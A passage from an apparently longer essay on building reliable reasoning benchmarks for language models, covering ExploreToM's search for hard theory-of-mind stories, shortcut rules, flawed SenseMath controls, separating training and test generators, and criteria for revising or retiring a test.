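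Larger numbers are a fault in a test of anything other than arithmetic, as they were in GSM-Symbolic's variants. Extra people and moves can likewise make a Nora story harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs. If accuracy on the reality questions falls as fast as accuracy on the belief questions when the stories get longer, the added difficulty probably has little to do with beliefs.

Most of the difficulty in existing theory-of-mind tests may come from reading the story and tracking events rather than from reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* describes a system that translates each story into a formal planning language, runs the events as a program, and gives the model a verified record of what happened. With this record, GPT-4o came close to human performance on three benchmarks. The result doesn't show that reasoning about beliefs is easy in general,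 because the system supplied much of the structure these benchmarks test.

### ExploreToM's search for difficult stories

Designers can also search for items that current models fail. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM this way in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, both because they wanted training data and because older tests had simple, repetitive plots that might make models look better than they were.

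A language model first proposes names, rooms, objects and containers that fit together. A program then builds the plot from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling somebody a fact. Each action has conditions (for example, nobody can enter a room they are already in) and updates a record of the state of the world and what each character believes about it. Some characters may watch in secret or get distracted, so one character can be wrong about what another has seen. The program computes every answer from this record.

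To find difficult plots, the researchers use A* search, a standard method for exploring many possible paths. It builds stories a few actions at a time and continues with the partial story that has the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The second term, *h*, is lower when random continuations are more likely to meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of people. In the hardest setting for GPT-4o, it got only 9% of the questions right. The search itself added little, since generating many stories and keeping the hardest gave accuracies only two points higher.

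A human annotator's answers matched the answer key on 99% of questions about plain plots but only 89% after a language model had rewritten the plots as prose, so the researchers used only the plain plots for testing.

Some form of selection was necessary. When Sclar and colleagues combined entering, leaving and moving objects at random, at least 78% of the stories left everybody with the same beliefs. Such stories can't test whether a model keeps different people's beliefs apart. But selecting for failure has a cost of its own, which shows up when the models take one another's tests (accuracy in %):

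| Stories selected to be hard for | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74 | 68 | 6 |

GPT-4o's lead over Llama ranges from 1 to 11 points, depending on which model's failures the search used. The last row is the fairest comparison because neither model influenced the choice of stories. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process for this reason. Gevers and colleagues add that items chosen from the failures of current models may no longer represent the task. A designer who needs to select items by model failure can use models that won't appear in the ranking, and also publish scores on unselected items.

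The search may also have selected for the wrong kind of difficulty. About half of ExploreToM's questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, so they only require keeping track of events. GPT-4o scored 37% on these and 58% on questions where the characters' answers differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are poor at tracking events, which is probably right. But the search rewarded failures of any kind, so it would also favour stories with confusing events.

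A test that is hard for a model can still be solved with shortcuts. On the ExploreToM questions that Zhong and colleagues audited, two simple rules together scored 87%. ExploreToM's search discards stories that the target model gets right, but this doesn't filter out questions that can be solved by a rule the model isn't using.

### Running the rivals again

Every repair changes which shortcut rules work, so the designer has to rerun all the rules on new items, including the rules that used to score badly. For average scores, the audit's threshold of 20 points above the best trivial guess is a reasonable warning level. For group scores, a rule that doesn't use information about who was in the room should pass no more groups than guessing does. The designer should then ask a language model for new shortcut rules, since its earlier suggestions were for a different generator. Where the answer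 is a rule, as in the train puzzles, running it on renamed items is another easy check.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a check like this on SenseMath, using a program they wrote to apply the quick methods without exact arithmetic. It correctly answered at least 70% of the problems designed for those methods and about 25% of the controls, which is chance with four options.

Their published examples show that one such program isn't enough. A control for the skill of ruling out options asks for 33 × 87 and offers 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871. Three of these can be ruled out without doing the multiplication, although according to the paper none can. The product must end in 1 because 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves 3031 and 2871, and it must be a multiple of 3 because 33 is, which rules out 3031. Another control, for the skill of rearranging equations, has one more number than the problem it is matched with,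 so it may be harder for reasons unrelated to the quick method. Two faulty examples don't invalidate 4,800 items, but a person who tried to beat the controls by hand would probably have found both.

### Keeping training and test generators apart

Developers who see a good generator will want to train on it, which spoils it as a test. The designer of a public test can't control who trains on it, so Zhong and colleagues are too generous in considering the datasets with shortcuts acceptable for evaluation and harmful mainly as training data.

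Changing the names or the random seed doesn't produce a separate test, and neither does using an older benchmark with the same kind of plot. Training Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM raised its score on ToMi from 68% to 95%, but ExploreToM's actions include all of ToMi's. On FANToM, which consists of long conversations, the score stayed near zero. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, since the training examples were much shorter. They may be right, but the ToMi result is still weak evidence of a general skill.

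A safer approach is to write separate training and test generators from the start, preferably with different people writing each, so that they differ in scenes, wording and order of events. The designer publishes the training generator but keeps the test generator's code private, releasing only a few sample groups from it so that others can judge their quality. Gevers and colleagues list private and regularly renewed tests, encryption and licensing among the defences against contamination. Testing a commercial model through its maker's servers still means sending the company the questions, but using new scenes for each round of testing reduces the risk of contamination.

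To check whether the two generators share a shortcut, the designer can take every rule that does well on the training generator and run it on the test generator. If a rule does well on both, a model can learn it from the training generator and use it on the test generator. Training a small model on one generator and testing it on the other is less informative, because a good result could come from either a shared shortcut or the target skill.

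### When to revise or retire the test

It is best to plan a benchmark's retirement before any scores exist. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that companies have little reason to abandon a test on which their models do well, and that designers may want to protect their earlier work. It recommends that every benchmark have a retirement plan from the start, a contact person, and a version number included in every citation.

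Their grounds for retirement include saturation, contamination, unbalanced answers and errors in the key. Some faults need only a partial repair, such as resampling the items or removing leaked ones. Others call for full retirement, and one of their examples is using the single-needle test to judge systems that have to combine several facts. They deliberately set no thresholds, so each designer has to choose some. For the Nora test, the plan might be:

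| If | Then |
|---|---|
| a rule that ignores who was in the room passes clearly more groups than guessing | add stories that defeat it and publish a new version |
| a check of the top models' failures finds errors in the answer key | correct the generator and rescore every model |
| chance could explain the gaps between the top five models at every difficulty setting | stop using the test to rank those models |
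| a model has trained on output from the test generator | discard that model's score |

Plotting scores from different versions of the template on the same chart is misleading, because a model that followed the "think" rule would seem to have lost an ability it never had.
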